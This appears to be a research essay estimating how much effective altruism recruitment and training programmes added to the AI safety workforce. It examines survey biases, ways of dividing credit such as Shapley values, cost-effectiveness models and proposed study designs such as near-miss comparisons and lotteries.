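| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 329 people in or fairly likely to enter work on catastrophic risks | Ad hoc, partly through recruiting programmes | Open Philanthropy | Mostly 2020–22 | Which four influences mattered most to your career path? | Influence, in a sample that leans towards programmes' alumni |
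| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 effective altruists | Open link | Rethink Priorities | Any year up to 2024 | How did you find EA and get involved? | None of the four for AI safety workers |
| AE Studio, 2024 | 124 alignment researchers | Open link, mainly on two forums | AE Studio | Early 2024 | Personality, values and opinions | None |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | 1,021 users who said it had increased their impact | Open link and personal requests | 80,000 Hours | 2011–22 | Did we change your plans, and what would you have done otherwise? | Influence and, roughly, counterfactual entry, for 80,000 Hours alone |
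| Alumni records | Former participants in MATS, BlueDot or Kairos programmes | Each programme's own lists | The programmes | 2021–26 | Where do they work now? | Contact with that programme |
| Harvard and MIT groups | Students | Organisers' counts and estimates | The organisers | 2022–23 | How many applied and stayed? | None |
| Tracing of policy staff | Fellows in government and think tanks | Public records and interviews | Newspapers | 2022–24 | Who pays them? | None |

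### Biases the studies share

None of these studies covers a random sample of AI safety workers, so none gives EA's share of the field. They also share several weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging three surveys reduces random error, but if all three overstate EA's role by half, the average will too.

The surveys depend on people's own accounts of what influenced them. Kairos instead looked up where its alumni worked, but someone's job doesn't show why they took it. People who left the field or disliked their first EA meeting are mostly missing from all of these studies.

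Most of the sponsors had a stake in the results, and they were connected to each other. Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours, which promoted the EA Survey. Open Philanthropy also let 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality use its 2020 questionnaire to evaluate their own effects, but left those answers out of its published results. The samples probably overlap too. An alignment researcher who joined an EA group in 2016 could have answered all five surveys in the table, and we might then count one career as five separate pieces of evidence.

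Some errors make EA's role look smaller than it is. People drop the label, officials may hide their ties, and questions that allow only four answers miss weaker influences. Errors that overstate EA's role are probably larger, because finding people through EA channels affects the whole sample and not just a few people's answers.

### Where the results disagree

The surveys differ considerably on which programmes mattered most. In 80,000 Hours' survey of its users, 61% said 80,000 Hours was the EA resource that had influenced their careers most, and 7% said the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a ratio of almost nine to one. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 80,000 Hours got less than twice as many mentions as CEA's conferences. The questions differed, but much of the gap must come from 80,000 Hours surveying its own users.

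EA Survey respondents called 80,000 Hours important about twice as often as EA groups (59% against 31%), but Open Philanthropy's 2023 respondents named university groups more often than 80,000 Hours. This difference is harder to explain. 80,000 Hours still leads in the EA Survey when the people it referred are excluded. One likely reason for the difference is that the EA Survey let people tick everything that had helped, which favours a website that helps many people a little. Open Philanthropy's respondents could give only four answers, and may have preferred the group where they made their friends. The university groups category in 2023 also included AI safety groups.

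The studies also differ in who counts as an effective altruist. AE Studio wanted people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The EA Survey accepted anyone with any engagement in effective altruism.

The studies' results also differ because they cover different periods. The share of EA Survey respondents who first heard of EA through LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to under 10% by 2024. A survey of people who entered AI safety early would therefore probably find a larger role for LessWrong than a survey of recent entrants, even if both surveys were accurate.

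Two surveys that recruited respondents differently had similar results on when people found EA. Open Philanthropy's respondents in 2020 had typically found it around 2015. A member of the EA Survey's team said they would have expected this, because only about a quarter of their own most engaged respondents had joined after 2017. Surveys of established people therefore show how people entered the field years earlier.

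### One career under four rules

Petra is an invented computer science student. Her university's EA group introduces her to AI safety, an 80,000 Hours adviser persuades her to apply for a research fellowship, and the fellowship leads to a job in the field. Suppose that with none of the three she would have done something else. There are at least four ways to divide the credit for her career:

- Full credit gives one whole career to every influence that played a part.
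- An equal split gives a third of a career to each.
- Counterfactual impact gives each influence the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.
- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is an influence's average contribution over all the orders in which the influences could have arrived.

To calculate Shapley values, let v(S) be the chance that Petra enters the field when only the influences in the set S are present. With n influences there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the credit for influence i is:

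credit(i) = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders of [v(influences before i, plus i) − v(influences before i)]

Three influences can arrive in six orders. The table shows which arrival takes Petra from not entering the field to entering it, in three different cases:

| Order of arrival | All three needed | Any one enough | Group needed, plus either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, adviser, fellowship | Fellowship | Group | Adviser |
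| Group, fellowship, adviser | Adviser | Group | Fellowship |
| Adviser, group, fellowship | Fellowship | Adviser | Group |
| Adviser, fellowship, group | Group | Adviser | Group |
| Fellowship, group, adviser | Adviser | Fellowship | Group |
| Fellowship, adviser, group | Group | Fellowship | Group |

These orders are imaginary, so it doesn't matter that Petra in fact met the group first. Each influence appears twice in the first two cases, which gives it 2/6, or a third of a career. In the last case the group appears four times and the others once each. The four rules then give:

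| Rule | All three needed | Any one enough | Group needed, plus either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 each, total 3 | 1 each, total 3 | 1 each, total 3 |
| Equal split | 1/3 each, total 1 | 1/3 each, total 1 | 1/3 each, total 1 |
| Counterfactual impact | 1 each, total 3 | 0 each, total 0 | Group 1, others 0, total 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each, total 1 | 1/3 each, total 1 | Group 2/3, others 1/6 each, total 1 |

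If Petra needed all three influences, she would not be in the field without any given one, so each has a counterfactual impact of one career and the impacts add up to three. If any one was enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the impacts add up to zero, even though she would not be in the field if all three were removed.

Most real influences change the probability that someone enters the field. Suppose Petra's chance of entering was 10% with no influences, 40% with any one, 60% with any two and 70% with all three. Removing one influence lowers her chance by 10 percentage points, so the three counterfactual impacts add up to 0.3 of a career. Removing all three lowers it by 60 points, or 0.6 of a career, which is also the sum of the three Shapley values of 0.2 each.

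The studies use different rules for dividing credit, mostly without naming them. A programme that lists Petra among its successful alumni takes full credit for her, and each influence she names in the 2023 survey also gets full credit. The 2020 shares of top factors were closer to an equal split, because each answer counted the same and Open Philanthropy usually halved the credit when an answer included two things. 80,000 Hours uses a rough counterfactual test to count plan changes.

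### The argument over double counting

Effective altruists have argued about these rules for years, mostly using donations as the example. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) compared EA organisations to offices at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, which separately estimated how many people each disease killed. For one poor country, the estimates for the four biggest killers added up to more than the total number of deaths.

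In Joey's example, someone donates $1,000 after contact with four organisations that each spent $500 recruiting that donor. Each reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The same could happen with careers. If four programmes each spend $50,000 on Petra, and she needed all four to become a researcher, each can report one new researcher for $50,000, although the total cost was $200,000. Joey thought the best remedy was independent evaluation, though it would be hard to do well.

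*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that there is nothing wrong with each organisation claiming the whole impact. In its example, a donor called Victoria gives $1 million to effective charities, but would not have done so if either a group that promotes giving or an organisation that recommends charities had been absent. Victoria and the two organisations each made a difference of $1 million, and so did the three together. Adding the separate claims is a mistake, because each compares the real world with a different imaginary one.

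Someone at 80,000 Hours told Joey that the problem was small in practice because the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. That is reassuring only if organisations can estimate their own effects well, but a year later 80,000 Hours found that it had badly overstated its effect on people's plans. Claims that total less than 100% can also be wrong. In the example of Petra's career, the separate claims added up to half of the joint effect.

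Rohin Shah raised what is probably the best objection to simple counterfactuals. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each would have a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project, because it would fail if either withdrew. If both try to maximize their own counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20.

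*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) answers a similar puzzle by looking more carefully at what the other people would do. If Bob will fund his own project whenever Alice funds hers, she should fund her own, because that leads to 20 units rather than 15. If Bob will put his money into the joint project regardless, she should join him. Shah accepted that a perfect calculation would give the right answer but doubted that organisations made such calculations. Asking alumni whether they would have changed careers without a programme doesn't show what other programmes could have done with the time they spent on those alumni.

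### Shapley values and their critics

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) proposed dividing credit by Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals. Shapley values always add up to the total, give equal credit to equal contributors, and give nothing to anyone whose presence never matters. The credit for two steps together equals the sum of the credit for each. Only the Shapley value has all four properties.

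Sempere uses the invention of calculus to show where simple counterfactuals fail. Newton and Leibniz invented it independently, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero, but Shapley values give each of them half the credit. Similarly, if an EA group and an AI safety group would each have recruited the same students without the other, a funder who evaluated them separately could conclude that neither had any impact, and close both.

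A funder can avoid that mistake without Shapley values by asking what would happen if it closed both groups. This fits the philosopher Derek Parfit's view in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). He rejected the idea that each contributor is responsible for a share of the total, but held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

One of Parfit's cases also shows the problem with choosing actions by one's share of the credit. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers all go to help. Three are going, and the fourth could instead save fifty other people alone. The fourth rescuer's share of the credit for saving the hundred would be only 25 lives, so a rescuer who chose by share would save the fifty and leave the hundred to die. Toby Ord made the same objection to Sempere. If Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice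 can add 15 units by joining or 10 by going elsewhere, but her Shapley value for joining is only 7.5, so she would go elsewhere if she chose by Shapley value.

One reader replied that this misuses the method, because money that Bob has already committed should count as part of the background. Another doubted that a large funder is ever the last to decide, since other funders adjust to what it does.

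A comment on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* suggests that the two sides are answering different questions, one about what to do and the other about how to share credit fairly. That seems right. A funder deciding whether to renew Petra's fellowship needs to know what would happen without it, given what everyone else will do. Someone dividing credit for a thousand careers needs shares that add up to a thousand.

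Shapley values can also move credit from recruiters to employers. When one job has three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, Sempere gives 75% of the credit to the organisation offering the job and about 8% to each applicant. By this reasoning, when thousands of people compete for a few hundred fellowship places, most of the credit should go to whoever created the places, and little to the student groups that supplied applicants. This assumes the applicants are interchangeable, but people who hire for AI safety jobs often say they are not.

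Dividing credit this way is hard in practice because it takes so much information. We would have to guess Petra's chance of entering the field under every possible combination of influences. Three influences have eight combinations, counting the one with no influences, and the 34 on Open Philanthropy's 2020 list have about 17 billion.

### Funders, groups, organisers and books

Suppose Coefficient Giving funds Petra's EA group, and the organiser who runs it lends her the book that gets her interested in AI. If she needed all of them, the funder, the group, the organiser and the book's author could each truthfully say that she would not be in the field without them.

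Shapley values don't settle this, because they depend on how finely we divide the influences. Suppose Petra needed only the group and the fellowship. If we count two influences, each gets half the credit. If we count the group's funder, organiser and book separately from the group, there are five influences with a fifth each, so the group's side gets 80%, although nothing about Petra's life has changed. Sempere gives a similar example, in which a charity sends reminders for a government vaccination campaign. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, and for about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

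EA's share of the workforce also depends on whether we count its programmes separately or together. If someone needed three EA programmes and one university course, EA gets three quarters of the credit when we count each programme separately, but half when we count EA as a single influence. We could first divide the credit between EA and everything else, then divide EA's share among its programmes. That would stop EA from getting more credit just for having more organisations, but we would still have to decide whether a professor, a parent and a news article count as one outside influence or three.

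How much credit a funder deserves also depends on what would have happened to the group without the funder's money. If another donor would have paid, or the organiser would have worked for free, the funder made less difference than the group did. Surveys rarely separate the funder's effect from the group's.

Survey answers that credit a personal contact can leave out the role of EA organisations. Some EA Survey respondents who first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact added that this person had sent them to 80,000 Hours. A member of the survey's team acknowledged that EA organisations had presumably influenced many of these contacts, but saw no way to capture that in the answers.

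Rachel Weinberg's account, which Asya Bergal published in 2026, shows how long these chains can get. Weinberg got into effective altruism through friends in high school. At a 2022 workshop she met someone who later took on a futurism conference called Future Forum, which she helped run. This inspired her to start her own event, The Curve, and she gives another person "counterfactual credit" for making her confident enough to try. Some of the credit for The Curve could go to each of her high school friends, the workshop, Future Forum, the person who encouraged her, and Coefficient Giving, which has funded the event.

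Even more people can claim credit for the same career when recruits go on to recruit others. Bergal argues for capacity building on the grounds that someone who gets an equally talented friend into the field can nearly double their own lifetime impact. Suppose Petra recruits a classmate, who recruits a second person, who recruits a third, who recruits a fourth, and none of them would have entered the field otherwise. Petra can claim four careers, her classmate three, the second person two and the third person one, which makes ten claims for four new workers. Counting only direct recruits gives the correct total of four, but it credits Petra with one career even though the field would have lost all four without her.

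## How many would have entered the field anyway

Max Nadeau makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving. In high school he decided that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for the process to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this. In an account that Bergal published, he calls getting to know Harvard's AI safety community "really counterfactual" and credits a 2022 workshop with a "major acceleration" of his career. Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which he can only guess. He might have found the field through the news about ChatGPT, through a machine learning course, or not at all.

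### Memory and self-reported causes

For *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students who wanted to take a study skills course to either the course or a waiting list. All the students had rated their own skills beforehand. When later asked to recall those ratings, the students who had taken the course remembered them as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such pattern. The course did not improve their grades. Former fellows could similarly give an AI safety fellowship too much credit by forgetting how interested they already were when they applied.

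People also misjudge what caused their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. They argued that people often explain their behaviour with whatever cause seems plausible. Someone who changed careers may therefore credit a call with a career adviser, which is a very plausible cause, and overlook a rejection from a bank the same week, which is less flattering and easier to forget.

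People probably know more about their career choices than about their choice of stockings, because career choices take much longer. The errors can also go the other way, since someone who now finds the risks of AI obvious may assume that they would have noticed them anyway. Even a fellow with a perfect memory wouldn't know which other programme would have accepted them, or who would have hired them without the fellowship.

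### What programmes have asked and found

Open Philanthropy asked about this in 2020, but Rose left the answers out of the rankings. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users whether they would have gotten involved in effective altruism without it, not whether they would have gotten a job in AI safety.

Training programmes have mostly relied on the same kind of question. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 of them, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and Horizon. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, had no stake in any of the programmes. No programme had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had relied on asking participants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

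The most useful estimate comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, because it draws on what people wrote before the course. Of 342 alumni, 18 were already working roughly full-time on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were at the time of the follow-up. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

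By BlueDot's interpretation, the course redirected at most 19% of the new entrants and helped the rest enter sooner. The 19% could be too high, because ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up and may have changed the plans of some of the 20. It could also be too low, because many people who want to work in AI safety never manage it, and a few of the 85 might have given up without the course.

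AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, paid Arb Research for an outside assessment. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants had become safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. Its preferred figure was 7.9%, but this falls to 1.6% (4 of 249 participants) if nobody who ignored its survey became a safety researcher because of the camp.

MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, and they could give more than one answer. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said taking classes. A good part of the group evidently expected to do safety research anyway, though those working alone and unpaid may not have continued for long.

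In the later *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. A further 10% said that MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The 78% figure doesn't separate "possibly" from "probably", and it concerns publications rather than whether people would have entered the field. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that MATS selects people who would have found their way into the field regardless. That is a reasonable suspicion, but being willing to do MATS unpaid doesn't show that someone would have found another way in if MATS had not existed.

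### The Center for AI Safety's models

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, tried to model careers with and without a programme explicitly. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four:

- the Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day programme for high-school students
- MLSS, the Center's own discontinued summer course for undergraduates
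- a well-funded student group at a leading university, modelled on the groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford
- stipends for undergraduates who do safety research

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant:

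QARYs = E × A × ∫ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

E is the value of the person's role compared with a research scientist's, and A is their ability. L is the time they spend on research, R its relevance, P their productivity compared with their peak, D the discount for work done later, and S the chance that they are still in AI. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

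The Center starts with a simple hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work from year 2 to year 60. With the programme they work on adversarial robustness (R = 1), and without it on something irrelevant to safety (R = 0). Each student therefore contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it. The total is 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. The students are as likely to become scientists either way, so the whole benefit comes from changing what they research.

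In the full models, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Research also loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so a year of work done eight years from now is worth about 0.17 of a year of work done today. The Center applies this discount because new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so early researchers have more influence on them.

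| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million | The same before adjusting for productivity, departures and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 | 340 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 2,800 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 18,000 |

For comparison, the Center estimated that paying an exceptionally able scientist to do relevant research for a year would produce 170 QARYs per million dollars, so the student group is almost as cost-effective as direct funding and the stipends are more cost-effective.

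The last adjustments cut the results by a factor of 20 to 70. They reduced the student group's result least, because the group included PhD students, who start doing research soon. The group would rank first of the four with a very high discount rate and tie for last with a very low one. The results depend even more on which research is considered relevant. The Center says that switching between two plausible views on this could change the final answer a thousandfold.

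A single professor working on a highly relevant topic could account for many of the student group's 50 QARYs, so they don't represent 50 extra researchers. Policy work doesn't count towards QARYs. The Center also modelled a social event at a machine learning conference, which cost $5,200, or about $15 per attendee. It came out at 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, about 85 times the figure for the stipends. The model assumed that the event shifted attendees' research very slightly, so an event could get that score without bringing anyone new into the workforce.

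The models are hard to use for estimating who would have entered the field anyway, mainly because participants' careers without the programme are an input. If a group's members produce 100 QARYs with the group and 90 without it, the gain is 10. If the true figure without it is 80, the gain doubles. The Center acknowledges that it adopted most of its inputs second-hand after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them, and that the Atlas organisers were too busy to check theirs. One reader asked which inputs came from the programmes' own data and which from the Center's opinions, which would have been very useful to know.

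Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, called these models, and some internal ones at Rethink Priorities, "pretty simplistic". He was planning a new organisation to support AI safety groups, and suspected that the models missed potentially large spillovers from university groups. For example, a member who never does research might persuade two friends to do it.

### An illustrative range

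If we assume values for what we don't know, we can use a survey figure to estimate how many workers community building added. The cases below are illustrative.

Suppose the field has N workers, and a share c of them credit recruitment programmes. Of those who do, a share a would have come anyway, s years later on average. Each person who would never have come works in the field for H years, and people who came sooner leave when they would have left anyway. Then:

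extra years of work = N × c × [(1 − a) × H + a × s]

Dividing by H converts the extra years into an equivalent number of full careers in the field. The calculation uses McAleese's figure of 1,100 workers in 2025 for N and 10 years for H. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme that its team was funding. The optimistic case uses that figure unchanged. The other two cases reduce it to 45% and 30% because Open Philanthropy found some respondents through the programmes themselves.

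| Illustrative assumptions and results | Optimistic | Middling | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who credit a programme | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Number of workers | 660 | 495 | 330 |
| Of these, share who would have come anyway | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Workers who would never have come | 330 | 99 | 33 |
| Time gained by each of the others | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Years from workers who would never have come | 3,300 | 990 | 330 |
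| Years from those who came sooner | 660 | 396 | 74 |
| Equivalent number of workers | 396 | 139 | 40 |
| As a share of the workforce | 36% | 13% | 4% |

The 80% in the middling case is close to BlueDot's split between people it sped up and people it redirected. There is even less evidence about the time gained. Catherine Brewer's guess of six months, which was about only one group of friends, falls between the sceptical and middling cases.

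So the same survey is compatible with programmes having added either a third or a twenty-fifth of the workforce. Most of that gap comes from the assumed share of people who would have entered the field anyway, since cutting the survey figure from 60% to 30% only halves the result.

The speed-up matters more if the work is urgent. Entering the field a year sooner adds 10% to a ten-year career. With the Center's 20% annual discount, though, ten years of work are worth only about as much as 4.5 years of work done today. The extra year comes first, when work is worth most, so it adds about 22% to the career's value. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years should care nearly as much about a programme that speeds people up as about one that redirects them.

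The range covers both kinds of recruitment because the 60% figure used to calculate it covers both. If only half of the respondents in that 60% had named an EA programme, every result for EA community building alone would be half as large. The calculation also assumes that people who joined after 2023 resemble those who joined before.

It also leaves out replacement. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the job. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 30 people said the programme had strengthened their CVs and 32 said it had improved their skills. A stronger CV may mostly help someone beat another applicant. If equally good people would have filled half the jobs, the middle case would fall from 139 workers to about 70.

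### Applicants just above and below the line

Data on people who nearly joined a programme could replace these assumptions. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. If the two groups were about equally promising, the programme probably caused any large difference in their later careers. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which often requires only a look at LinkedIn.

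The design depends on selection being noisy near the cut-off, and some evidence suggests it is. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again later. The ratings hardly changed on average, but individual ratings moved a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

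In 2018 Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early-career grant with those who had narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because those who lost applied for other grants less often. A similar study of a fellowship would compare people who were narrowly admitted with people who were narrowly rejected. Because rejection can itself change a career, that comparison wouldn't show what would have happened if the fellowship hadn't existed.

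Applying the design to MATS would take some care. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and a language model scored those who passed a first screen. The MATS selection analysis reports that roughly the top 600 went forward, mentors then ranked the people who applied to them, and about 120 got offers. The only sharp numerical cut-off is at around the 600th place, where few applicants are likely to have had much chance of an offer. It would be better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on that mentor's waiting list.

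Small numbers are a serious obstacle to comparing admitted and rejected applicants. Suppose 75% of the people a programme admits end up in the field, compared with 60% of similar people it rejects. Even a simple comparison would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 75% and 70%, it would need about 1,250 in each. A discontinuity design would need even more people. ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp, takes about 30 people at a time, and the research programme LASR Labs takes 12 to 16, so they would have to pool their data.

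Rejected applicants also apply elsewhere. If half the people MATS narrowly turns down go on to another fellowship, the study measures how much better MATS is than other fellowships, and it will understate the fellowships' combined effect. The same applies to EA groups, since people can join AI safety groups or take online courses instead.

Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a different objection in the discussion of the audit. The three best participants in a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss study would find no one comparable among the rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that these people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the programme may make its biggest difference to those near the admission cutoff. Both points seem right. A funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for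 70 places instead of 60, but not to decide whether the programme should exist.

### Lotteries, staggered openings and long follow-ups

Random admission would avoid most of these problems. One reader of the audit suggested that MATS hold a lottery among its best applicants for a single round. Ryan Kidd, its director, objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and would not accept people they hadn't picked. He estimated that AGI was only a few years away, so he thought every class mattered, and the results would take 6 to 18 months to arrive. He added that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and doesn't require that each hire depend on it. Other readers thought a lottery would be unfair to the strongest applicants. One replied that the order of the top candidates is mostly noise, and that people who know the rules in advance have little to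 complain about.

Introductory courses could do this much more easily. The Harvard and MIT course of autumn 2022 had far more applicants than it enrolled, so the organisers could have assigned some of the places by lottery and followed up with everyone. A waiting list is gentler than rejection, but once the people on it take the course the following term, the comparison can measure only the effect of a few months' delay.

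Another option is to compare universities that got groups in different years. Suppose one university's graduates supply two AI safety workers a year before a group opens there and eight a year afterwards. Over the same period, a similar university with no group goes from two to five. The group's effect would be (8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3 workers a year. Subtracting the second university's increase removes the growth that would have happened anyway, including the effect of ChatGPT. But groups don't open at random. Harvard's founders started theirs among students they already knew to be interested, so its numbers might have risen faster anyway. Students at universities without groups can also join online courses and SPAR, which would make the measured effect too small. And with only a handful of workers a year from each university, a reliable answer would require data from dozens of universities.

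The closest thing to such a study that Thomas-Walters found within effective altruism is Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), which surveyed EAGx conference attendees and a comparison group to see whether the attendees had changed more. This is clearly better than surveying attendees alone, but people who choose to go to a conference might have changed differently from the comparison group even without it. The conferences' admissions process could have supplied a comparison group of narrowly rejected applicants, but Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't use it.

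Following people from their first meeting at least avoids relying on memory. BlueDot did something like this with its 2022 applications, and the students at the University of British Columbia did it on a very small scale, but neither had a comparison group.

Cost is now a weaker objection to a retrospective study. Programmes already hold their application scores, and Kairos has shown that an AI agent can find out where former participants work. Kairos is also building a database of participants and job applicants who have agreed to share their information. Programmes would need consent or a legal assessment before using old applications for research. Thomas-Walters answers Kidd's point about urgency by noting that a retrospective study wouldn't make any class worse.

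ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim for a comparison group with its next class. Kidd said that MATS was updating its analysis, and that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS but never published them. Publishing them would be an easy way to learn more, even if they turn out to rest on the same self-reports.

### Recruiting for a famous cause

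Recruitment may make less difference now that AI is so widely discussed. When Nadeau was at school, someone could worry about AI for years without learning that the field existed, and an EA group could tell them about it. People can now learn much of this from the news. 80,000 Hours itself attributes part of the field's growth to the general surge of interest in AI. With about 2,200 people competing for 120 offers at MATS, one more keen student may just take a place from another. Zurek's review of the field's needs supports this view, since it finds the worst shortages among senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers.

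The counterargument is that fame makes people easier to recruit. 80,000 Hours notes that many people are already worried about AI, so anyone making the case for working on it doesn't have to start from nothing. Worrying about AI is also very different from changing jobs because of it. Bergal thinks that programmes and events often make people take a career change seriously after they have followed the subject online in a detached way. Money may help too. One reader of Bergal's post expected donations from Anthropic's staff to make capable people scarcer than funding.

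Recruitment could also add more people in total even if it changes the decisions of a smaller share of candidates. Suppose that in 2021 a university had 50 students who might work on AI safety, and 10% of them, or five people, entered the field only because of a group there. If there are now 500 such students and 2% enter only because of the group, it adds ten people, provided the field has jobs for them.

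As AI safety has become better known, the effect of EA groups has probably fallen more than that of fellowships, because a large part of what EA groups did was introduce people to the subject. Fellowships still offer a mentor and a reference. EA groups may keep an advantage with people who would never have signed up for anything about AI, but there are no figures on how many of these people now enter the field.

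Employers' hiring records could settle part of the argument. Thomas-Walters suggests looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and why searches fail. If senior posts stay empty for months while junior ones fill within days, persuading an experienced manager who had never considered AI safety would add a worker, while persuading one more student mostly would not.
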